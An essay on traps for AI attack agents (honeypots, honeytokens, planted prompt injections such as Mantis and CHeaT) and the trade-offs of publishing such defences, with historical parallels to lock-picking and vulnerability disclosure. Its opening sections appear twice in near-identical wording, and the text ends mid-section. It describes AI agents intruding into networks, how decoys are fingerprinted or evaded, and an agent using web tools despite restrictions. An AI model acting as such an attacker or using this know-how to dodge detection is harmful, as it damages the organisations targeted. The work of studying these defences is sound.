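# Publishing defences against AI attackers when the write-ups become training data

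## How traps for AI attackers work and how a write-up can reach the attacker

Defensive deception is a branch of computer security in which defenders plant things that have no real use, such as a fake password or an empty server, and watch for anyone who touches them. Honest users have no reason to, so touching one is a strong sign of a break-in. Defenders have done this for decades, and since late 2024 some have also designed traps for AI attackers, which are language models that use tools to carry out intrusions largely by themselves. Many of these defenders publish what they build so that others can copy it. Human attackers could always read these write-ups, but now the write-ups can also enter the training data of language models, and an attacking model can look them up while it works.

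On 26 April 2025, an intruder exploited a flaw in an automated workflow that Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, ran on GitHub, a site for hosting code. The intruder copied a set of secrets, including a fake key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. When the intruder ran a tool to check which of the stolen keys worked, the fake one set off an alert, and the company says its staff contained the intrusion within minutes. That August, Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explained the trap for others who wanted to set one up. It described roughly how many fake keys the company had planted, where they were, how its team created and monitored them, and which cheaper versions an intruder's tools could recognise. The post is a public web page of the kind that developers gather in bulk to train language models, so a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on it, and an intruder may be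 using that model.

### Decoys and traps

Decoy is the general word for anything planted in this way. A honeypot is a fake system or service with no real use. A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or link that raises an alert when someone uses it. Vendors often call honeytokens "canary tokens", the term in Grafana's post. They cost so little that a company can plant thousands of them, and they can be hard to tell from the real thing. For example, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, used fake keys that look just like real AWS keys to find out what happens when a developer leaks one.

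Honeypots take more work, though less than they used to. In 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a design in which a short program accepts connections, lets the intruder in through a deliberately weak login, and passes every command to a commercial language model that answers as a Linux machine would. With a different instruction, the same program imitates a smart fridge. Talos concedes that the fridge would not fool a skilled human for long. The honeypot is meant for AI attackers, which Talos thinks trade stealth for speed and lack the awareness to notice a fake. Talos infers this from how such systems work, not from a trial.

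Anti-agent traps also exploit how language models work. An attacking model has to process whatever the target sends back, and it may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such sentences prompt injection, and they usually worry about attackers using it against honest users' assistants. A defender can use the same weakness to expose an AI attacker, delay it, feed it false results or stop it.

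Two research teams arrived at this idea independently in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, wanted to know whether AI attackers existed outside the laboratory. They put weak-looking servers on ten internet addresses in various countries and planted plain-language requests where an intruder would see them, such as in the login message. An ordinary attack script cannot follow such a request, so a visitor who complies is either a human or a language model. They used response time to tell the two apart, since a human needs several seconds to read and type, whereas their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Over about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, among which they identified eight possible AI agents. The true number could be lower, since one of the cases they describe responded at a human pace, or higher, since an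 agent that ignored the requests would have looked like a script.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system designed to disable the attacker. Mantis runs a fake service beside the real ones. The fake service sends back planted text only after an agent breaks into it, and a human at a terminal would not see that text. In its milder mode, Mantis leads the agent into an endless tree of invented folders, where the agent keeps searching and its operator keeps paying for the model's time. In its aggressive mode, Mantis induces the agent to give the defender access to the agent's own machine, which raises legal questions about hacking back. The researchers ran three publicly available attack agents against three easy practice machines, ten times for each combination of settings. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in six to ten runs out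 of ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent of runs, and the trap had its intended effect in about 95 per cent.

Those figures are out of date, since they describe 2024 models that had no information about Mantis. Members of both teams later worked together, and Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found planted instructions unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. They warn that a failed attempt is worse than useless because it immediately shows the agent that it is in a hostile environment. Instead of planting instructions, they use a fake service that makes requests a real one might make, such as requiring a written change record before it releases credentials. The defender then infers which model is attacking from the names it declares and the way it writes. This inference was right about 90 per cent of the time across 15 candidate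 models.

### AI attackers in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the threat no longer looked as remote as it had when eight million attempts turned up only eight possible agents. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes an attack on the software company ConnectWise, and a wider espionage campaign, to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX coordinates a team of agents from scouting a target to copying out data, and its user can plug in any language model.

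Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government, had been breaking into organisations in government, defence, finance and other sectors since September. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, although most of its targeting failed. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate cloud environments) targeted at a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, nearly all of which ran into account lockouts.

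It is less clear how much of this the agents did alone. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, an analysis by Huntress, another security company, finds Huntress' own records consistent with Microsoft's account and describes scripted tooling that a human operator steered. "Largely by itself" is therefore a matter of degree. Other incidents also support the wider trend. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its subsidiary Mandiant, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google sees both state groups and criminals adopting them.

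Decoys have been tried against ARTEX itself, in a design that shows how far the field has moved from simple planted text.

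## How traps for AI attackers work and how a write-up can reach the attacker

Defensive deception is a branch of computer security in which a defender plants things that have no real use, such as a fake password or an empty server, and watches for anyone who touches them. Honest users have no reason to touch them, so contact is a strong sign of a break-in. Defenders have used this method for decades, and since late 2024 some have also designed traps for AI attackers, which are language models with tools that carry out intrusions largely by themselves. Many of these defenders publish what they build so that others can copy it. Human attackers could always read these write-ups, but now the write-ups can also enter the training data of language models, and an attacking model can look them up while it works.

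Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software, planted such decoys, caught an intruder with one and then published the method. On 26 April 2025 the intruder exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated workflows on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and copied a set of secrets, including a fake key to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. When the intruder ran a tool to check which stolen keys worked, the fake one set off an alert, and the company says its staff contained the intrusion within minutes. In August Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explained how others could do the same. It described roughly how many decoys the company had planted, how its team created and monitored them, where they sat, and which cheaper versions an intruder's tools could recognise. The post is an ordinary public web page, of the kind that developers gather in bulk to train language models. A model trained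 in 2026 may well have been trained on it, and the next intruder may be using that model.

### Decoys and traps

Decoy is the general word for anything planted in this way. A honeypot is a fake system or service with no real use. A honeytoken is a fake credential, file or link that raises an alert when someone uses it. Vendors often call honeytokens "canary tokens", the term used in Grafana's post. Honeytokens cost so little that a company can plant thousands of them, and they can be hard to tell from the real thing. For example, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, used fake AWS keys that look just like real ones to find out what happens when a developer leaks such a key.

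Honeypots take more work, though less than they used to. In 2026 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a design in which a short program accepts connections, lets the intruder in through a deliberately weak login, and passes every command to a commercial language model that answers as a Linux machine would. With a different instruction, the same program imitates a smart fridge. Talos concedes that the fridge would not fool a skilled human for long. It built the honeypot for AI attackers, which it thinks give up stealth for speed and lack the awareness to notice a fake. Talos bases this view on how such systems work, without a trial to support it.

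Anti-agent traps work because an attacking language model has to process whatever its target sends back, and may treat a sentence in that material as an instruction. Security researchers call planting such sentences prompt injection, and they usually worry about its use against honest users' assistants. A defender can also use it to expose an AI attacker, delay it, feed it false results or stop it.

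Two research teams developed this idea at about the same time in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, wanted to know whether AI attackers existed outside the laboratory. They put weak-looking servers on ten internet addresses in various countries and planted plain-language requests where an intruder would see them, such as in the login message. An ordinary attack script cannot follow such a request, so a visitor who complies is either a human or a language model. Response time helps separate the two, because a human needs several seconds to read and type, whereas the team's own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Over about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, and the team identified eight possible AI agents among them. The true number could be lower, since one of the cases they describe responded at a human pace. It could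 also be higher, because an agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like a script.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system designed to disable the attacker. Mantis runs a fake service beside the real ones and waits for an agent to break into it. The fake service sends back planted text only after the break-in, and a human at a terminal would not see that text. In its milder mode, Mantis leads the agent into an endless tree of invented folders, where the agent keeps searching and its operator keeps paying for the model's time. The aggressive mode induces the agent to open its own machine to the defender, which raises legal questions about hacking back. The researchers ran three attack agents against three easy practice machines, ten times for each combination of settings. The agents succeeded in six to ten runs out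 of ten without Mantis, and in fewer than 3 per cent of runs with it. The trap had its intended effect in about 95 per cent of trials (the defence success rate).

Those figures come from 2024 models that had no warning of Mantis, and they are now out of date. Members of both teams later worked together on *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which found planted instructions unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. They warn that an attempt can also immediately alert the agent that it is in a hostile environment. They replace the instructions with a fake service that asks for things a real one might, such as a written change record before it releases credentials. The defender then infers which model is attacking from the names the model declares and the way it writes. This inference was right about 90 per cent of the time across 15 candidate models.

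### AI attackers in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, attackers were using AI agents in real campaigns, although an earlier count had found only eight possible agents in eight million attempts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes an attack on the software company ConnectWise, and a wider campaign, to a group it calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. ARTEX coordinates a team of agents through every stage of an attack, from scouting the target to copying out data, and its user can choose any language model.

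Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government, had been breaking into organisations in government, defence, finance and other sectors since September. In several cases the intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation, although most of their targeting failed. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the sign-in attempts reached more than 2,250 tenants (customers' separate cloud environments) at a rate of 2,900 attempts per minute. These were attempts, not breaches, and Greig adds that lockouts made up nearly 98 per cent of the activity.

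It is less clear how much of this the agents did alone. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, an analysis by the security company Huntress, finds Huntress' records consistent with Microsoft's account and describes scripted tools that an operator steered, so "largely by itself" is a matter of degree. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its subsidiary Mandiant, describes other recent intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google sees both state groups and criminals adopting these frameworks.

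*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) later tested decoys against ARTEX itself. In its design, a language model reads a web application's source code before any attack and plans decoy pages and honeytokens to suit it. If a visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy or sends an attack to a spot that the plan marked as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which gives deceptive answers after a delay of a few seconds. ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 undefended test applications, and 15 of 20 in a second set. With the decoys it compromised none, though nine of the first 40 had no valid run in the basic version of the defence. ARTEX's exploits still worked in about half of the defended runs, but on the isolated copy. On 30 of 120 defended tasks it also reported a planted fake secret as genuine. ARTEX was given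 no procedure for detecting deception, so the results do not settle how well an attacker would do if it knew that decoys might be present, how they work or how to recognise them.

### What a write-up can reveal

A write-up about decoys can contain four kinds of information, or layers of disclosure, and an author can publish some and withhold others.

*Existence* is the fact that decoys are in use. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), posted two days after the break-in, disclosed little more than this. It reported that one of the "thousands of canary tokens" across the company's code and infrastructure had been triggered. A reader learns that any key found at Grafana may be fake, but not which keys are.

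*Design* covers how a decoy works and what triggers it. Talos published its program and the instructions for the language model in full, so a reader could have the honeypot running the same day.

*Fingerprints* are details that let an intruder tell a decoy from the real thing. Grafana's August post mentions that a common scanning tool recognises the free version of one honeytoken without trying it. This information helps defenders avoid the free version, but it also helps intruders detect it. Roh and colleagues likewise report that some component names distinguished their isolated copy from the real application, and they tell anyone who deploys the system to hide them.

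*Placement* is where the decoys sit. In the same August post, Grafana Labs says it keeps fake AWS keys among the stored secrets of its GitHub organisation and of each code repository, and puts other kinds of honeytoken in shared documents and unused web subdomains.

How many defenders a disclosure affects depends on what it reveals. Revealing a trap's design affects everyone who uses that design, and revealing a product's fingerprint affects everyone who runs that product. Revealing where a trap is placed affects a single organisation, which can move a honeytoken in an afternoon. In that respect, placement resembles the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

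Authors already choose what to withhold, though not always along these lines. Roh and colleagues plan to release their software and the decoy plans, but they withhold the reference exploits and the attackers' full logs because those contain working attacks that a reader might copy. Withholding these items does not protect the decoys.

### Four routes from the page to the attacker

A write-up can reach an AI attacker through a model's general training, a developer's effort to make models resist a trick, the attacker's instructions, or a web search during the attack. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how developers build and release models.

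| Route | Who must act | Time after publication | Layers it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive pretraining | A model developer, without any interest in decoys | Many months, often more than a year | Existence and design; fingerprints if many pages repeat them; placement hardly ever |
| Training to resist a known trick | A model developer, on purpose | Months, with the next model version | The design of anti-agent traps and the wording they use |
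| The attacker's prompt or fine-tuning | The attacker, or whoever maintains the attack tool | Hours for a prompt, days or weeks for fine-tuning | All four |
| Live web search | The attacking agent, if its operator has left search switched on | Minutes, once a search engine lists the page | All four |

Passive pretraining begins when a developer's software copies the page, along with a large part of the web, into the pretraining corpus, the body of text on which a language model is first trained. The delay arises because the developer must then train, test and release the model, and an attacker must adopt it. How much usable knowledge a model retains from a single page is a separate question, but it is more likely to learn an idea that hundreds of pages repeat than a detail that appears on one. Mantis was designed to use this kind of learning to the defender's advantage. Its decoy services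 are of kinds that are often the weak point in "capture the flag" contests, hacking exercises that serve as a public source of security knowledge for language models, so attacking agents should be drawn to them.

Models can also keep repeating old text from their training data. In the *Say Shibboleth* experiments, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of a Claude model from October 2024 at least once when a trap prompted them to identify themselves. Pasquini and colleagues think it likely that such names are common in training data, or that developers had trained some of the models on other models' output.

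Deliberate training can weaken a trap even when the attacker knows nothing about it. Prompt injection endangers ordinary users, whose assistants read web pages and emails that a criminal may have tampered with, so developers have good reason to train models to ignore planted instructions. They can use a published anti-agent trap as another training example, regardless of who wrote it or why. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues wrote that the success of Mantis depended largely on whether developers could change models to resist it. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* described models and the software around them as increasingly trained and built to resist planted instructions. The effect is uneven because ARTEX accepts any model, and an old or weak one may still follow the instructions in an old trap. Such training also has little effect on honeytokens such as fake keys, which contain no instructions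 to ignore and work as traps when someone tries to use them.

An attacker who has read a write-up can act on it the same day by adding a few lines to the agent's instructions, telling it to expect decoys, distrust a certain kind of login or ignore certain phrases. The Mantis paper notes that attackers who know the defence can tell their agents to bypass its known decoys or filter out its stock phrases. The paper treats this as partly reassuring, because a human must then take part in an attack that was supposed to run without one, and that takes time and money. This is less reassuring when attackers share tools, because the maintainer of an open-source framework can write the warning once and every user who updates gets it. Fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains a model further on chosen examples, could build in the same suspicion without a prompt, but it takes more skill and a model whose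 weights the attacker can obtain. Researchers have begun to test agents with such warnings in their prompts.

Live search lets a write-up reach an attacking agent without the delay of model training and without a person having to read it. An agent that has found a set of keys at a particular company could search for the company's name and "honeytoken" before trying any of them. If the agent's operator has never read the write-up, live search is the most likely way for the agent to learn where the decoys are, because a search engine can easily find a single post about one company, while a pretrained model is unlikely to have retained it. Attack frameworks have the tools to do this. ARTEX can search for and fetch web pages, and although Roh and colleagues disabled those tools and confined the framework to an internal network, they still had to discard seven runs because it had used a web tool.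 Those runs are evidence that such an agent turns to the web during an attack, but they don't show that it looks for write-ups about decoys.

Taking a page down closes these routes only in part. It may stop a live search from finding the content once the search engine drops the page and no copy remains elsewhere. It does not remove the content from a corpus that a developer has already collected or a prompt that an attacker has already written. Copies can also persist, as they did with ARTEX, which its author withdrew in October 2026 after the attacks became known. Arete, a company that responds to security incidents, found that attackers could still get it from archived copies and from versions that others had made. Arete was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running it.

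## The case for publishing in full

Some researchers think that defenders should publish everything and build traps that still work against an attacker who has read about them. They argue that secrecy mostly shields weak defences from criticism, and that attackers will find out how a trap works anyway by running into it, taking it apart and telling each other. They also think secrecy hurts defenders, who repeat each other's mistakes when they cannot read each other's work.

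Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) put this view into practice in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. They describe 15 techniques for hiding things from AI attackers, exposing the attackers or stalling them, such as planting a false note that a server has no known weakness. With the paper they released CHeaT, a tool that automatically inserts such text into a defender's files. They also released the practice machines from their tests and a dataset of 4,233 booby-trapped items, including files, web pages and login banners. They published the prompt they had used to warn their own test attacker about the traps, which real attackers can also copy.

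They concede in their ethics statement that others could misuse the techniques, but believe that openness serves "defenders far more than attackers", because public scrutiny lets researchers foresee threats and remove them. They call it "unsustainable" to rely on attackers not knowing how a defence works, an approach known as security through obscurity.

They did delay releasing one part of their work, the files of "token mines", until a month after the paper came out. Token mines are rare fragments of text that make certain models produce nonsense and lose track of their task. On 28 April 2025 they reported the fragments to Meta, Mistral and TII, whose models were affected, and suggested stopping a model from writing when its confidence in the next words drops sharply. The delay protected ordinary users of those models, since anyone could use the same fragments to disrupt an honest assistant.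 It was not meant to keep the trap secret from attackers, and a developer who adopts the suggested fix also stops the trap from working on its models.

The young field of anti-agent traps offers some support for the claim about repeated mistakes. Ayzenshteyn and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no earlier defence against AI attackers, although the Mantis paper had appeared in 2024. Teams can evidently duplicate even published work, and they would have no way to avoid duplicating work that was never published. The CHeaT experiments showed that adding prompt injection generally made traps less effective, often because the model recognised the manipulation. A defender planning to copy Mantis could learn this from the paper instead of from a failed trap.

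### Locks, ciphers and software flaws

Locksmiths had a similar dispute in the 1850s. Alfred Charles Hobbs, a salesman for a New York lock company, came to England around the time of the Great Exhibition of 1851 and picked two of the country's most respected locks, made by Bramah and Chubb. The press followed the story closely, and some people worried that open discussion would teach burglars their trade. Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), edited by Charles Tomlinson, replies that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and already know more about picking locks than honest people could teach them, while buyers lack the information. It compares the case with an earlier scare over adulterated milk in London. Timid people had feared that an exposé would teach milkmen how to cheat, but the milkmen already knew, and only the customers learned anything.

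The other side also had a point. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, another book of the 1850s, wrote that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", at least those with the right tools and fingers. Price adds that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, but that very few people knew this, luckily for the owners of safes. This detail supports both sides, because it shows that the method was never really secret, but also that a published method can do little harm for years if hardly any thieves read about it. Obscurity gives less protection against language models, since developers train them on encyclopaedias and much else that few burglars would read.

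The dispute also led to a better lock. According to Price, the Bramah lock that Hobbs picked had stood in the firm's window for so long without a challenger that it lacked at least three of the firm's more recent improvements. Bramah fitted its current parts to this lock, its most famous, only after Hobbs had beaten it in public. The firm then put the lock back on display with the challenge still open.

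In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs proposed the rule for military ciphers now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should have to stay secret. The rule is practical because an army has to share its method with many people and cannot easily replace it after the enemy captures a manual, whereas two correspondents can change a key quickly. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the rule as one of the main design principles of modern cryptography. It pairs the rule with the mathematician Claude Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the system, and contrasts both with security through obscurity.

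Advocates of publication often cite Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An army can follow this principle and still keep the manual secret, so the case for publishing also depends on the premise that outsiders will find weaknesses the designers missed and report them. Cryptographers generally accept this premise for ciphers, because many experts have the skill and motive to attack a new one, but there are fewer such experts for decoys so far.

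Many people who found software flaws took openness further by posting the details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with working attack code and before any fix existed. This practice is known as full disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, summarise the argument that followed. Supporters said that publicity pushed software makers to release fixes early, and opponents said that it left users defenceless. CERT/CC, a centre that collects reports of flaws, was more cautious. It published warnings with links to any available fix and enough technical detail for users to protect themselves.

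The usual compromise today is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five exceptions in 12 years. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

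### What disclosure did to patches and attacks

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the claim that publicity makes companies fix their products sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that published reports of flaws, and estimated how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch, a software update that fixes a flaw. Disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which the researchers suggest is because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and vendors valued its analysis. That finding favours publishing with a coordinator over simply posting to a mailing list.

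Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, used figures that the team had made available for 2001 to 2003 to plot the share of flaws that remained unpatched over time. The plot runs against the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches, but it does not adjust for differences between flaws. Vendors fix severe flaws faster, so if finders tend to report those privately, private reporting will look faster than it is. The 29-day figure therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the kind of flaw.

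Studies also disagree on whether open-source vendors patch faster than closed-source ones. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that they did, but *Is open source security a myth* (2011), a study of 17 widely used software packages, found no significant difference. Making code public may do little to speed up patching unless someone reports the flaws they find and someone else has a reason to fix them.

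The other half of the argument is about how attackers respond to publication. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks on 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003. They checked the traffic for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws and found attacks on only 44. They estimated the effect of publication by comparing the change in attacks on published flaws with the change for flaws that were still secret. By this method, publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed about 0.48. These estimates are shaky, because a second method, which compared each flaw with itself over time, gave an effect of only about 0.11 for publishing and showed more attacks after patches.

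When the researchers allowed for the passage of time, attacks jumped after publication and then declined. They also found that patches gave attackers useful information. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied it, and 40 days after when there was no patch. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed.

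One finding in the study supports the claim that attackers already know about some flaws that are kept secret. Attackers exploited 28 per cent of the flaws that were still secret, compared with 22 per cent of those that were public but unpatched and 9 per cent of those with a patch. The comparison is rough, though, because the sample never contained more than 38 secret flaws at a time and many of the patched ones were years old.

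The strongest evidence against full disclosure comes from *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), which compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the potential targets and were more likely to occur. The total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in each flaw's life. The effect was larger in periods with many new reports, which suggests that attackers took advantage of defenders who were busy with other flaws.

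These results are more compatible than they first appear. Publication speeds up both attackers and defenders, so its value depends on whether defenders can act first. Coordinated disclosure is meant to let them do so by giving the maker a head start. All of these studies predate AI attackers, which have since shortened the time defenders have to act.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

In May 2026, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day window rests on outdated assumptions, including that the person who found a flaw is probably the only one who has spotted it. The 30 minutes is the time needed to build an exploit (a working attack on the flaw), whereas the 16 days in the honeypot study ran until the first recorded attack. Even so, a defender who once had days to install a patch may now have less than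 an hour.

Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available. An embargo, in which a few people prepare a fix while everyone else waits, is hard to maintain if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

In November 2026 two organisations that report many flaws shortened their deadlines within days of each other.

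| Organisation | Previous policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Up to 90 days for a fix, plus 30 days for users to install it | Full details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists; 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days; full technical details 45 days after a patch | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others; full technical details 30 days after a patch |

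In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains Project Zero's reasons. The extra 30 days gave users time to install a patch before the details came out, but attackers can now work out the details from the patch almost at once. Silvanovich thinks the delay can even put users at risk by giving them "a false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

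Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) puts more weight on rediscovery. If one model can find a flaw, another increasingly can too, and the company says it is seeing this more often. A long embargo then leaves users unaware of a flaw that attackers may already know about.

Both policies move towards openness, but both still delay publication. Project Zero is cutting its deadline in stages because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed. They also feared that companies would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones, or would give up on deadlines they could not meet. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full details, whereas Project Zero will publish on the set day even if the patch came out the day before. Anthropic also allows more time for software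 that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that a process based on human judgement and trust is still needed despite the pace of AI.

The rediscovery argument is strong for some decoys and weak for others. An attacker can download a honeypot program, run it and look for fingerprints, just as a researcher can search a program for flaws, and AI makes both jobs quicker. Keeping a fingerprint secret therefore probably gains little time. But an outsider has no such way to discover which of a company's stored keys are fake, however capable the model, because that information exists only inside the company.

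### A decoy has no patch

Disclosure of a flaw normally ends in a patch, and this is where the analogy with decoys runs into trouble. The simple model that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang use to explain attackers' behaviour makes the difference clear. Suppose an attacker launches *k* attacks at random, a share *n* of users have the flawed software, and a share *θ* of those have installed the patch. The expected number of successful attacks is then

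*k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*).

Publishing the flaw exposes it to more attackers, but it also prompts users to take precautions. As *θ*, the share of vulnerable users who have installed the patch, rises towards 1, the attack stops being worth the effort. If 1,000 attacks hit a population in which half the users have the flaw, the attacker can expect 500 successes before anyone patches and 50 once nine in ten of the vulnerable users have patched.

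A write-up about a decoy informs attackers, as one about a software flaw does, but it does not prompt their targets to fix the weakness. An intruder who has learned to recognise a decoy keeps that advantage for as long as the defender uses it. The defender may not notice, because a fake key that nobody touches looks the same whether no intruder came or an intruder recognised it and moved on. A company with an unpatched flaw can at least find out that it is exposed by checking its software version.

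It is also unclear whom a researcher should warn first. If a honeypot product has a fingerprint, its maker can remove it, and coordinated disclosure works as it does for any other software. But if a trap relies on a weakness in language models, the model's developer is the one who can fix it, and the fix helps the attacker. Warning the model makers about the token mines was right for the sake of their users, but it also gave the makers what they needed to make the trap useless. A disclosure deadline doesn't resolve this conflict, because it only delays the loss of the trap.

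Supporters of publication reply that a redesign can serve the same purpose as a patch. Bramah could change its lock after Hobbs had learned to pick it. Similarly, a defender can reword a planted message, rename a component or replace one kind of fake key with another. Supporters add that patches were never as dependable as the analogy assumes. In the honeypot study, 77 of the 328 flaws had no patch, and the researchers thought that many users were slow to install the patches available. Silvanovich notes that software makers are trying other remedies, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program. If supporters are right, a flaw and a decoy differ less than they seem to.

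Supporters of full publication also argue that defenders need outside review to learn that a decoy is weak. A team that tests its own decoy in private tries only the attacks it can think of, and a criminal who finds a fingerprint that gives the decoy away has reason to keep quiet about it. Grafana Labs and Roh and colleagues, for example, have published such fingerprints, and a defender who reads about them can fix the problem before deploying a decoy. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested attackers that could consult excerpts from their own paper, because they assumed real attackers would do the same.

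The reply is convincing where someone maintains the decoy and can reach the people who use it. A company can replace its own honeytokens quickly, and the maker of a commercial honeypot can send out an update. The reply is weaker for free tools and sample texts, which defenders may copy once and never look at again. Someone who planted the CHeaT texts in 2025 may not hear that attackers have learned to spot them. Software users have warning services and public databases of known flaws, but decoy users have no comparable system. Attackers who share a tool, however, can get such warnings with its next update.

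Peer review also does not require everything to be public. Reviewers need the design, the test results and enough examples to look for weaknesses, and a research team could send them the complete set of planted texts in confidence. Supporters of full publication would answer that a few chosen reviewers are a poor substitute for everyone who might want to look for weaknesses. Although the Bramah lock was displayed in a shop window, nobody showed that it could be picked until an uninvited salesman from New York did.

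## The case for holding back

Unlike a good lock, which still works after a burglar has studied it, a decoy works only while the intruder believes it is real, so a defender who explains how to recognise one makes it useless. Supporters of holding back therefore think that defenders should describe their decoys only to people who need the information for defence.

Language models strengthen the argument for holding back. A human intruder who reads a write-up of a decoy is only one attacker, but if a model learns from it in training, every copy of the model can use the knowledge in every attack, even if the people running it have never heard of the decoy.

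Secrecy about a decoy also seems easier to justify than secrecy about a software flaw. A software maker that hides a flaw leaves its customers in danger, whereas a company that keeps quiet about its own fake keys endangers only intruders. In a piece published by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, a researcher who accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" argues that obscurity does provide some security, because it makes an attacker do more work. In this view, obscurity becomes a problem when owners learn of a flaw and try to hide it indefinitely. Secrecy is somewhat harder to justify for commercial decoys, since a buyer needs to know whether intruders can recognise them.

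In a 2011 paper on information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several ways true information can do harm. Specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without details. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to information that was already available. These hazards are relevant to a common defence of publication, that attackers could have found the material anyway. An article that gathers scattered fingerprints into one list adds no new facts, but it saves an attacker the search and gives a language model another copy to learn from.

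### When disclosure helps security

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy helps. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) begins with two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while a wartime poster warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases.

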